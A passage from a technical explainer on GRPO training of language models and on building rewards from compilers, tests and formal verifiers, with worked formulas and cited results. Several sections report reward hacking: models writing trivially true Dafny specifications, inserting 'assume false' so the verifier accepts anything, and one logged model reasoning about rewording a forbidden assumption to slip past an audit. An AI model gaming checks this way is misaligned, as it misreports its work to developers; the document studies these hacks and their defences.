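Generating attempts is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the texts. GRPO corrects for this, as PPO does, with a ratio ρ for each token, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio enters a term u for each token, and the full objective averages these terms:

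$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big), \qquad J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\bar{u}_1 + \dots + \bar{u}_G}{G} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where ū_i is the sum of u over the tokens of attempt i, divided by the attempt's length. At the first update every ratio is 1, and apart from the last term the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with advantages in place of rewards and a division by length. Later, once a token in a passing attempt has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was, the clip stops that attempt from pushing it any further. In a failing attempt the push stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. The usual ε is 0.2. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its ratios stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect.

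*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per batch, and its developers found that the clip restricted what the model could learn. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the upper limit, while for a token with a probability of 0.9 the limit is 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. The clip therefore restricts increases only for less likely tokens, and in early runs the answers to some prompts became nearly identical. The developers raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability. They kept the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Answers became more varied, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38. Another variant, GSPO, applies the clip to whole attempts instead of tokens. It is more stable, but according to *DCPO*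 (2025) it discards more than 10% of the responses that had a usable advantage.

The last term in the objective is the optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. It is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output distributions differ. One purpose of such a penalty was to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which is less of a concern when a program supplies the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the term because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

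### Two divisions that change the lesson

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty on long failures. Each token in a failing 2,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as a token in a failing 200-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses steadily grew longer. The paper's replacement, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead.

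Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes the goal of training. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without this division, the average update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the pass rate, or seven-eighths of it for a group of eight. The update is smaller than the gradient because each attempt's own reward is part of its baseline, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. With the division, and in large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. A small gain in pass rate on a very hard or very easy prompt therefore counts about five times as much as the same gain on a prompt that the model solves half the time.

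The table above shows that even after dividing by σ, the whole update is largest for prompts whose attempts split evenly between passing and failing. The division only narrows the difference between these prompts and lopsided ones. *What Broke & Why* treats it as a flaw that makes GRPO concentrate on lopsided prompts and neglect evenly split ones, but that is true only of individual advantages, which reach 2.65 when a single attempt passes. Narrowing the difference can also be useful. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. In short runs the choice may hardly matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths for 80 steps, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Those gaps are no larger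 than the difference between random seeds.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight pass. Such a group has no effect on the weights, except through the KL penalty if there is one. For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight attempts is wasted if they all pass or all fail. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and the chance that all eight pass is the same at a pass rate of 99%. At 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred is wasted.

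Real datasets contain many prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Larger groups help, but slowly, and at a 1% pass rate, 53% of groups of 64 still contain no success. Bay and Yearick also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95% of the value it would have in a very large group. A prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts, while one with a 5% pass rate needs 69. With eight attempts, the 5% prompt gets on average about half of the large-group update.

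*DAPO* discards groups in which all the attempts pass or all fail, and keeps sampling other prompts until the batch is full. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of its changes, though the developers added it last and its effect might have been different in another order. The discarded attempts still take computing time, as *What Broke & Why* points out. At a 1% pass rate, a developer would need about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one group with both a pass and a failure. Discarding groups also doesn't help the model with a prompt it always fails, because other prompts replace it in the batch. Partial credit can separate better failures from worse ones, and a warm start on demonstrations or a better choice of tasks can raise the pass rate.

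### SFT and rejection sampling as special cases

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and reinforcement learning with a single formula. Each method takes texts from some source, computes the gradient of their log-probability and multiplies it by a weight, so the methods differ only in where the texts come from and how the weights are set.

| Method | Source of the texts | Weight on an accepted text | Weight on a rejected text |
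|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | 1 | No rejected texts |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model as it was before this training | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO, when 2 of 8 pass | The current policy | +1.73 | −0.58 |

SFT trains the model only on the reference text. If a reinforcement learning checker accepts only that exact text, the expected reward is π(reference), the probability that the model writes it, and the gradient is π(reference) × ∇log π(reference). SFT moves the weights in the same direction but without the factor π(reference). If the model would write the reference once in a billion attempts, reinforcement learning would need about a billion attempts to find it, whereas SFT can train on it at full strength immediately.

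Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lies between SFT and reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the checker filters out the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted about 39,000 correct attempts and 98,000 incorrect ones in a reinforcement learning run with eight attempts per prompt. GRPO can use both kinds, while rejection sampling would discard the incorrect 71%.

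The derivation above suggests that, for any one prompt, rejection sampling with fresh successes moves the model in the same direction, on average, as training on successes and failures together. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE also gives failures a weight of zero, and adding a baseline doesn't change its average update. But rejection sampling lacks the baseline's noise reduction, which can matter a great deal when batches are small. The offline version has an additional problem, because its texts come from a fixed earlier model and resemble the current policy less and less as training continues.

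The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* fit this account. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, online and offline rejection sampling did about equally well early on, but the online version later moved well ahead. GRPO beat both. However, GRPO used graded scores from a trained reward model, while rejection sampling used a simple rule for correctness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of penalising failures. One variant in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reinforced only above-average attempts, and its results did not differ much from standard GRPO over 80 steps. A blog essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reports that repeated SFT on a model's own successes does worse than reinforcement learning in practice, but it gives no figures.

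### Bits per attempt

A pass-or-fail verdict carries a full bit of information only when passing and failing are equally likely. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the useful information from k attempts at k × H(R) bits, where H(R) is the verdict's entropy, or uncertainty. Eight attempts supply about 6.5 bits at a 25% pass rate and about 0.65 bits at a 1% pass rate.

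SFT has a target at every token, and the less the model expected a token, the more bits that token supplies. A 1,000-token reference that averages half a bit per token supplies 500 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when attempts run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning. By its count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total.

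A pass-or-fail verdict can improve a model a surprising amount, given how little information it carries. Morris and colleagues suggest that most of the bits in a reference solution are irrelevant to the task, since the SFT loss treats wording and logic alike. In reinforcement learning, the features that matter correlate with reward, and the rest average out.

If so, reinforcement learning should need very little room in the weights, and there is good evidence that it does. Thinking Machines used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, an add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 76% to 91% with GRPO, but only to 83% with SFT. However,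 the size of the gain depends on the set-up. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same benchmark, so part of the improvement from 76% may come from following the expected format.

A later experiment suggests that having a target at every token isn't itself the problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) used the same kind of tiny add-on to compare direct reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, where a teacher supplies the token targets. On maths, distillation reached about 10% higher reward in the same number of steps. The student learned from its own texts, unlike a model in ordinary SFT, so the weakness of SFT in the 13-parameter test may come from training on text the model didn't write, not from the number of targets. But the teacher had itself been trained with reinforcement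 learning, so distillation still depended on verdicts collected earlier.

Pass-or-fail verdicts are enough only when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs. The blog essay gives the example of learning a language from scratch, which would take far more bits of information than such rewards can supply.

### The price in computing

Another essay, *bits per sample*, breaks learning efficiency into samples per unit of computing and bits per sample, and argues that reinforcement learning is worse on both for most of training. In SFT the whole reference already exists, so the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel. In reinforcement learning the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently, and then the software processes the finished attempts again to compute the update.

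For answers of 10,000 tokens, SFT on one reference answer processes 10,000 tokens. GRPO with a group of eight answers generates 80,000 tokens and then trains on them, but the eight pass-or-fail verdicts provide at most eight bits of information. *DAPO* sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts before every round of updates, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer. Each round therefore required generating up to 168 million tokens to get at most 8,192 bits, not counting the groups that were discarded.

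As tasks get longer, the model must generate more tokens for each bit of information, because a longer attempt still ends in a single verdict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that attempts of more than 10,000 tokens yield less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. Unlike a plain verdict, error messages from compilers and verifiers can add information about where an attempt went wrong.

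## Building a reward from compilers, tests and proof checkers

GRPO can use any number as a reward, so what a model learns depends on which programs the checker scores differently. Training on whether code compiles can make a model's programs compile much more often without making them much more correct. Stricter checkers cover more of what a developer wants but take more work to set up, and models have found ways to satisfy even strict ones without doing the intended task.

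### What each checker accepts, and at what cost

| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | What it misses | Cost of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or compiler | The text follows the language's rules | Nearly all errors of logic | Milliseconds for a short program |
| Static analyser | The tool found none of the errors it looks for | Every other kind of error | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Unit tests | Correct results on the tested inputs | Errors on all other inputs | The program's running time, up to a limit |
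| Program verifier | The program meets its specification for every input | Anything the specification leaves out | Seconds, sometimes minutes |
| Proof assistant | The stated theorem follows from the rules of logic | A theorem that differs from what its author meant | Seconds to minutes |

A static analyser examines code without running it. Suppose the model writes `return m` instead of `return n` in `fib`. Python's compiler accepts the function, because Python looks up names only when the code runs, but a static analyser reports that `m` is undefined. Compilers for C++ and Rust do much of this checking themselves. Many analysers raise false alarms, which lower the reward for correct code during training.

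Tests require running code that nobody has read, so developers run it in a sandbox (a sealed environment) and stop it after a set time. Because of the time limit, a test can reject code that a verifier would accept. The two-line `fib` meets its specification, for example, but a test that calls `fib(45)` may time out.

Program verifiers need time limits too. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed 30 seconds per call for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, a verifier for Python. They counted a timeout as a failure, so a correct program with a slow proof scored the same as a wrong one. Computing time was not the main obstacle, however. One training step of their largest model took about an hour. Just over half of that was spent updating the weights and a third generating text. All the scoring, including verification, fitted into the remaining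 time because verifier calls ran while the model was still writing other attempts.

People's time is the larger expense. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Writing proofs adds to that time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) puts the usual ratio in published projects at three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

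Proof assistants such as Lean can express a wider range of mathematics than Dafny or Verus, but they automate less of the proof. Also, when the theorem concerns a model of the software, the proof does not cover the software itself. Tan's example is Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions. Its formal specification is in Lean while the production code is in Rust, and Amazon relies on extensive testing to check that the two agree.

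### Rewards for code that compiles

CompCoder, built by Wang and colleagues in 2022, used compiler feedback as its reward. They fine-tuned CodeGPT, a small code model, on Python functions, then trained it with PPO on a reward of +1 if the code compiled and −1 if it didn't, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. A third stage trained a discriminator, a small network on top of the model that predicts whether a finished program will compile. At inference, the model generated five candidates and the discriminator picked one.

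In the main test, the model had to restore the last 25 tokens of a function. The table shows how much each part contributed. Edit similarity is higher when fewer characters must be changed to turn the model's output into the original code.

| Version | Compilation rate | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT with SFT only | 46.8% | 64.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.5% | 64.7 |
| With discriminator training | 64.9% | 65.5 |
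| With both | 83.1% | 64.4 |
| With both, and the discriminator choosing the output | 94.5% | 64.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the compilation rate by about 30 points, and the rest of the gain came from the discriminator. Edit similarity hardly changed. Wang and colleagues did not run the completed functions, so their results don't show whether more of them worked, and they named unit tests as the next step. They also noticed that a model can pass the compiler without writing any code, because a blank string compiles, and so does an empty completion if the code before it is already valid. The drift penalty discouraged such outputs during training, and the evaluation counted blank ones as failures.

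A year later, Shojaee and colleagues added more terms to the reward in their system, PPOCoder. When tests were available, code earned +1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Two more terms measured how much of a reference solution's structure also appeared in the program. One compared syntax trees, the nested structure of statements and expressions, and the other compared data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. The fourth term was a drift penalty.

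The comparison terms give a failing program some credit for resembling a correct one, but like SFT, they also penalize correct programs for differing from the reference. If the reference for `fib` is recursive, a correct loop has a different syntax tree and data flow, so it receives less reward than a correct recursive version.

On the same kind of 25-token completion task, PPOCoder raised the compilation rate of the CodeT5 model from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share of completions identical to the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%. Other completions may also have been correct, but this task had no tests to check them. On APPS, a set of programming problems with tests, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of problems on the first attempt, against 1.30% for CodeT5 after SFT and 1.71% for CodeRL. Compared with SFT, that is an increase from about 65 to 87 of the 5,000 test problems. The low scores partly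 reflect the limited ability of these small models, for which APPS was hard. Still, the contrast between the two tasks is a reason not to treat a high compilation rate as evidence of working code.

RLCF, another method from 2023, combined the compiler's checks with a discriminator, a second language model that compared the generated program with a reference.

### Partial credit for tests

PPOCoder gives the same reward, −0.3, to a program that fails one test and one that fails all of them. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed separates the two, but that fraction can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Lambert's three tests for `fib` use the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns its input passes the first two and earns two-thirds of the reward. A function with the correct recursion that returns 1 for both starting values passes only the second test and earns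 one-third, although a programmer could fix it by changing one value. VeRPO, a method from 2026, also gives partial credit but gives harder tests more weight.

Designers also usually add a bonus for passing everything, so that a complete solution stays well ahead of a partial one. Ma and colleagues did this when they trained a model to fix reported bugs in real software projects. The reward for a patch is

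$$s_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\text{target tests fixed}}{\text{target tests}} - \frac{\text{other tests broken}}{\text{other tests}} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{all targets fixed, nothing broken}]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The model never sees the tests used for scoring. A patch that fixes two of four target tests and breaks one of 50 others scores 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, while a complete fix scores 4. A patch that changes nothing scores 0 and submitting no patch scores −0.5, so attempting a fix is usually worthwhile.

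A reward can depend on speed as well as correctness. If a tool can prove that two pieces of code always give the same results, a developer can use a compiler's output as the correct reference and reward the model for equivalent code that runs faster. This reward keeps rising as the model's code becomes faster than the compiler's, whereas a model trained to imitate the compiler could at best match it.

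### Specifications that require too little

A verifier's result depends on the specification, so the specification is an obvious weak point when the model writes it. In their experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the model a Dafny program without a specification and required it to return the program with one. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, which state what must be true of the inputs, and postconditions, which state what the program guarantees about its results. The model also had to supply loop invariants, which are statements that hold before a loop starts and after every pass. Dafny needs them because it cannot follow a loop through an unlimited number of passes.

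Yan and colleagues searched public sources for Dafny code and kept only about 1,200 usable programs, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python code into Dafny and add specifications. When a program failed verification, they returned it to the model with Dafny's error messages, for up to ten rounds. This produced most of a dataset of about 20,000 programs without anyone annotating individual examples.

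They kept SFT short, with about 3,000 examples and less than 40 minutes of training, to teach the model Dafny's syntax without making its habits hard to change. GRPO then used 4,500 other programs, with four attempts at each. The first version of the reward had one term for valid syntax and one for passing the verifier.

Models trained on this reward passed the verifier far more often, partly by leaving out clauses that were hard to prove and adding ones that were trivially true. One board game program had postconditions such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. Another output ended a condition in `|| true` ("or true"), which makes any condition hold. A third program had to find the grid cell that contains the letter p. The reference specification guaranteed that the returned position held a p, while the model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less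 than the grid's size.

To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a third term, which they call the subset reward. It compares the new precondition P and postcondition Q with those of the reference specification, and Dafny itself checks both conditions:

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}}, \qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The arrow means "implies". The first condition requires the new specification to cover at least the inputs that the reference covers, and the second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the results. For `fib`, the reference precondition is n ≥ 0 and the reference postcondition is that the result equals the nth Fibonacci number. A specification that guarantees only a non-negative result passes the verifier but fails the second condition, because a non-negative number may not be the nth Fibonacci number. A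 specification with an impossible precondition, such as n < 0 and n > 0, also passes the verifier, because there are no inputs on which the program could violate it, but it fails the first condition.

The largest model, with 14 billion weights, gave these results on 512 held-out programs:

| Training | Passes the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.4% |
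| SFT | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| SFT, then the syntax and verifier rewards | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| The same with the subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verifier reward, the pass rate rose by 30 points while the share of strong specifications rose by only three. The subset reward lowered the pass rate by seven points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18. With the verifier reward, the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, had a pass rate of 92.8%, nearly the same as the largest model's, but only 20.7% of its specifications were as strong as the reference.

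The gains partly carried over to harder programs that chain several functions together. The share of strong specifications rose from 4.7% after SFT to 7.7% after reinforcement learning with the subset reward. SFT was brief by design, and reinforcement learning used more programs and much more compute, so these numbers don't show what longer SFT would have achieved.

Unlike the original verifier reward, the subset reward needs a reference specification for every program. But the reference is a minimum that the model can improve on rather than a text to copy. For about 8% of programs, at least one of the model's 128 attempts contained a meaningful postcondition that went beyond everything the SFT model produced in 128 attempts. The figure was over 17% for a variant trained without the verifier term. That term discourages ambitious clauses, because a single clause that Dafny cannot prove loses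 the reward.

Weak specifications cause similar trouble when someone else writes them. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs for given specifications derived from APPS. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting specifications that did not capture the original problem. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, and training with several attempts per task then raised the pass rate on the remaining ones from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the drop from 58.1% to 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was spurious.

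### Scoring a proof by its obligations

Ma and colleagues fixed the specification in advance and tried to get more information from each failed proof. They trained on two kinds of task, both made from programs with known proofs. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its proof annotations (the loop invariants, assertions and other hints the verifier needs) and must write them. In code generation, it receives only the specification and must write both the program and the annotations.

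The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions and receiving the result of each. In an episode of up to 20 turns, it can verify its program, run it, check it for forbidden changes, or submit it. It may submit more than once, and the best submission counts.

A failed verification comes with a list of the proof obligations that the verifier could not establish. Ma and colleagues sort these into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety (for example, that an array index is within bounds), loop invariants and termination. If a task has N_c obligations in category c and the verifier reports e_c failures there, the obligation ratio Ω is

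$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The sums cover only categories in which the task has obligations. A program that does not compile gets Ω = 0. The weights w depend on the task. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. In annotation repair, invariants have weight 1, postconditions 0.5 and the rest 0.25. With equal weights, code with trivial invariants and an unproved postcondition had scored about as well as code whose postcondition was proved in a simple case.

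The environment counts the obligations, N_c, once, by verifying the task's original program before the episode starts. If it counted them in each submission instead, a model could raise its score by adding trivial obligations. For example, a program that fails one of two obligations scores 0.5, but adding eight invariants that are just "true" would raise the score to 0.9.

For annotation repair, the counts also include hidden probes. Each probe is an annotation from the reference proof, which the model never sees. The environment inserts the probe into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. A loop invariant would not work here because the verifier assumes that an invariant holds at the start of a pass when checking that it still holds at the end, so the probe would help prove itself. When Ma and colleagues tested submissions with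 only trivial invariants, most of the probes passed as invariants, but only about a third as many passed as assertions. They also dropped every probe that the unannotated program already satisfied. This removed about two-thirds of the candidates on DafnyBench, a collection of programs written by people, and left most of its repair tasks with no probes.

A separate integrity audit checks each submission for two kinds of cheating. Its specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Changes of layout pass, but any weakened, strengthened, missing or extra clause fails. Its proof check searches for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as an `assume` statement. The full score is

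$$s = \Omega - 1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{audit failed}] - 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{proof check failed}] + 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{verified and audit passed}]$$

The proof check is part of the audit, so a forbidden assumption costs 4 points in total.

### Four candidates scored by hand

One logged repair task is a method that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The code keeps a counter and sets a flag to true whenever the counter equals 1. The model's logged scores are consistent with one postcondition and two invariant obligations, both from hidden probes. With the repair weights, Ω is then (0.5 × postcondition ratio + 1.0 × invariant ratio) / 1.5. The first two candidates below come from the log, and the last two are made up to show the penalties.

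| Candidate | Ω | Audit penalty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly claims that the counter never exceeds 1 | (0 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Complete proof | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Replaces the postcondition with "true" and adds no annotations | (0.5 + 0)/1.5 = 0.33 | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Puts `assume false` on the first line | 1.00 | −4 | 0 | −3.00 |

The first candidate leaves the postcondition and one of the two invariant obligations unproved. In the third, the new postcondition is trivially true, so the verifier accepts the program, but both probes fail. The fourth makes the verifier assume `false`. Anything follows from a false statement, so the verifier can then prove every later obligation, including the probes. Without the audit, the third candidate would score 2.33 and the fourth would score 3.00, the same as the complete proof.

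The model needed four submissions to get from the first candidate to the second, scoring 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 and 3.00. The third submission reached an Ω of 1 without verifying, because the only assertion still failing was one the model had added. A binary reward would have given 0 to all three failed submissions.

Partial proofs that leave the specification unchanged score between 0 and 1, and submissions that alter it score between −1 and 0. An episode without any submission scores −1.5. Before that rule, the share of such episodes rose over the first twenty steps of a run, because most early submissions scored near zero and submitting nothing was no worse. The two ranges overlap at 0, because a program with an altered specification that proves every obligation gets the same score as an unaltered program that does not compile. One logged submission with an altered specification did score 0.

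Graded scores matter most in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose the best submissions in four episodes score 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.9, −0.9, +0.3 and +1.5, whereas a binary reward gives four zeros. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores ten times closer together would produce the same advantages. A small difference in partial credit can therefore change the weights as much as a large one, so it is important that partial credit ranks failed attempts correctly.

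The large penalties also caused a problem when Ma and colleagues first trained with a learned value model, or critic. Training reward rose while performance on held-out tasks fell. The value model had learned to predict the penalties, which can be identified from surface features of a program, better than the obligation ratio. GRPO, which has no value model, avoided this problem.

The audit's specification check is stronger than its proof check. The specification check compares a program with a known original, which leaves little room for error. The proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so a construct missing from the list would get through. In one logged episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model used an unchecked assumption, the verifier accepted the program, and the audit scored it −3. On its next turn, the model reasoned about whether a differently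 worded assumption would pass. Audit failures on DafnyBench started at 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size, and fell to almost none for the largest model over training.

### Binary and graded rewards compared

Ma and colleagues compared four versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each percentage is the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks whose final submission passed both the verifier and the audit.

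| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| SFT on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The two rewards performed about equally on annotation repair, differing by two programs out of 129. On code generation, the graded reward led by 28 programs out of 124, far more than chance would explain.

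Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model. Ma and colleagues first trained a model to repair annotations, froze its weights, and used it to rewrite the annotations of each program that the code-generation model submitted. The better of the two versions counted, so a bad rewrite did no harm. Without this repair model, the score was 88.7%. That is still almost 18 points higher than the binary-reward version, which had its own repair model, trained with a binary reward.

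Their explanation is that a binary reward gives no signal when a whole group fails. That is probably part of the reason, but the untrained model already solved 66.1% of held-out tasks, so many groups in training must have contained a success. The graded reward also scores an altered specification or a forbidden assumption below an honest failure, while the binary reward gives all of them 0. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these penalties from that of partial credit.

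Partial credit has clearer support on SWE-Proof, a harder benchmark with Python models of real bug fixes, each about 146 lines long. The untrained model solved only 3.1% of the annotation-repair tasks, so nearly all the reward came from partial proofs at first. Training raised the rate to 68.8%, but there was no run with binary reward for comparison. On code generation, training raised the rate from 56.3% to 100%. All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, and the three below 100% don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks in the held-out set that Ma and colleagues describe, which has 58 repair tasks and 109 code-generation tasks. Each percentage may come from only 32 tasks, which would make the 100% less impressive.

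Model size also mattered. Dense models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained 8 to 13 points on DafnyBench code generation, but none scored above 54%. None solved more than 3.4% of SWE-Proof repair tasks, so partial credit was not enough for weak models to learn those tasks.

The skills transferred to some extent. The model trained on Dafny improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on code generation with Verus, although this training included neither Rust nor the Verus verifier. About 70% of its turns on the Verus tasks contained no valid action, apparently because it struggled with the syntax.

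A proof about a model of software is weaker evidence than a working fix. When Ma and colleagues asked for both a verified Python model of the bug fix and a patch to the actual project, the system verified 87.2% of the models at its last evaluation, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the hidden tests. The share of patches that passed had risen from 59.6% during training. In a run without the specialist, that share started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and ended at 63.3%, with no clear trend.

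### Whether the SFT comparison is fair

The SFT model scored 40 points below the model trained with the graded reward and 13 points below the untrained model, possibly because its training did not match the evaluation. It learned to produce a finished program in a single turn, but the evaluation used the 20-turn environment, where a model has to issue commands in a set format, read the verifier's messages and revise its program. The reinforcement learning models had practised this for more than a hundred steps. SFT may have taught the model something about proofs while weakening its ability to work as an agent, and the benchmark would measure only the net effect.

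Ma and colleagues instead suggest that finished proofs show what a repaired program looks like but not which repair to try next. Their logs fit this explanation, since the model recovered from a failed first submission in 53.7% of cases by the end of training on code generation, up from 38.2% early on. But SFT could also teach this skill if its examples contained failed submissions and the repairs that followed, so the result is stronger evidence against these particular references than against imitation.

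Checkpoint selection also affects the numbers. For every trained model, Ma and colleagues reported the saved version that scored highest on the held-out tasks. The main runs lasted 110 to 185 steps with an evaluation every five, so each had 22 to 37 chances at a lucky score. Chance variation on 124 programs is about four points, so the best score probably overstates the true rate by a few points. The untrained model had no such advantage. The binary reward's lead over it, 71.0% against 66.1%, is only six programs and could largely be due to selection. The graded reward's lead is too large for that. SFT came last despite the same selection, so a mismatch between its training and the test is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

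SFT trained the model to reproduce the reference proofs. The code-generation model was never shown them, but its specialist had trained on rewards that included hidden probes taken from those proofs, so some of their content reached the final system indirectly. A fairer test would train the SFT model on complete multi-turn episodes that ended in a verified program, choose checkpoints on a separate set of tasks, and score every model once on programs not used to choose checkpoints.

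## Measuring how often the checker is wrong before training

A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Developers can measure the rates of both before training by running the checker on outputs whose correctness they already know. These rates predict a good deal about training if the mistakes are random, but much less if the checker makes the same mistake every time.

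### How different checkers go wrong

Programs that check mathematical answers against a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones. They extract the answer from a response, tidy it up and compare it with the reference, and any of these steps can fail. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, and four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same library, math-verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. In math-verify's default setting, 93% of the wrongful rejections came from white space or punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Real responses contain such variants less often than Xin's test set, so the rates in a training run would be different.

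Xin also found a false positive. One checker treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, but none when it was smaller.

Test suites accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones, because they try few inputs. For example, the version of `fib` that stores three answers passes Lambert's three tests, which is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that increasing the number of tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, lowered pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. Tests also produce false negatives, as when the correct two-line function times out on `fib(45)`.

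Language models used as checkers also tend to accept wrong answers too often, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based matcher on competition maths accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, so a checker's type does not reliably predict its errors.

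### What random errors do to the signal

Suppose the chance that a checker accepts an attempt depends only on whether the attempt is right. It accepts right attempts at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). Let c be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

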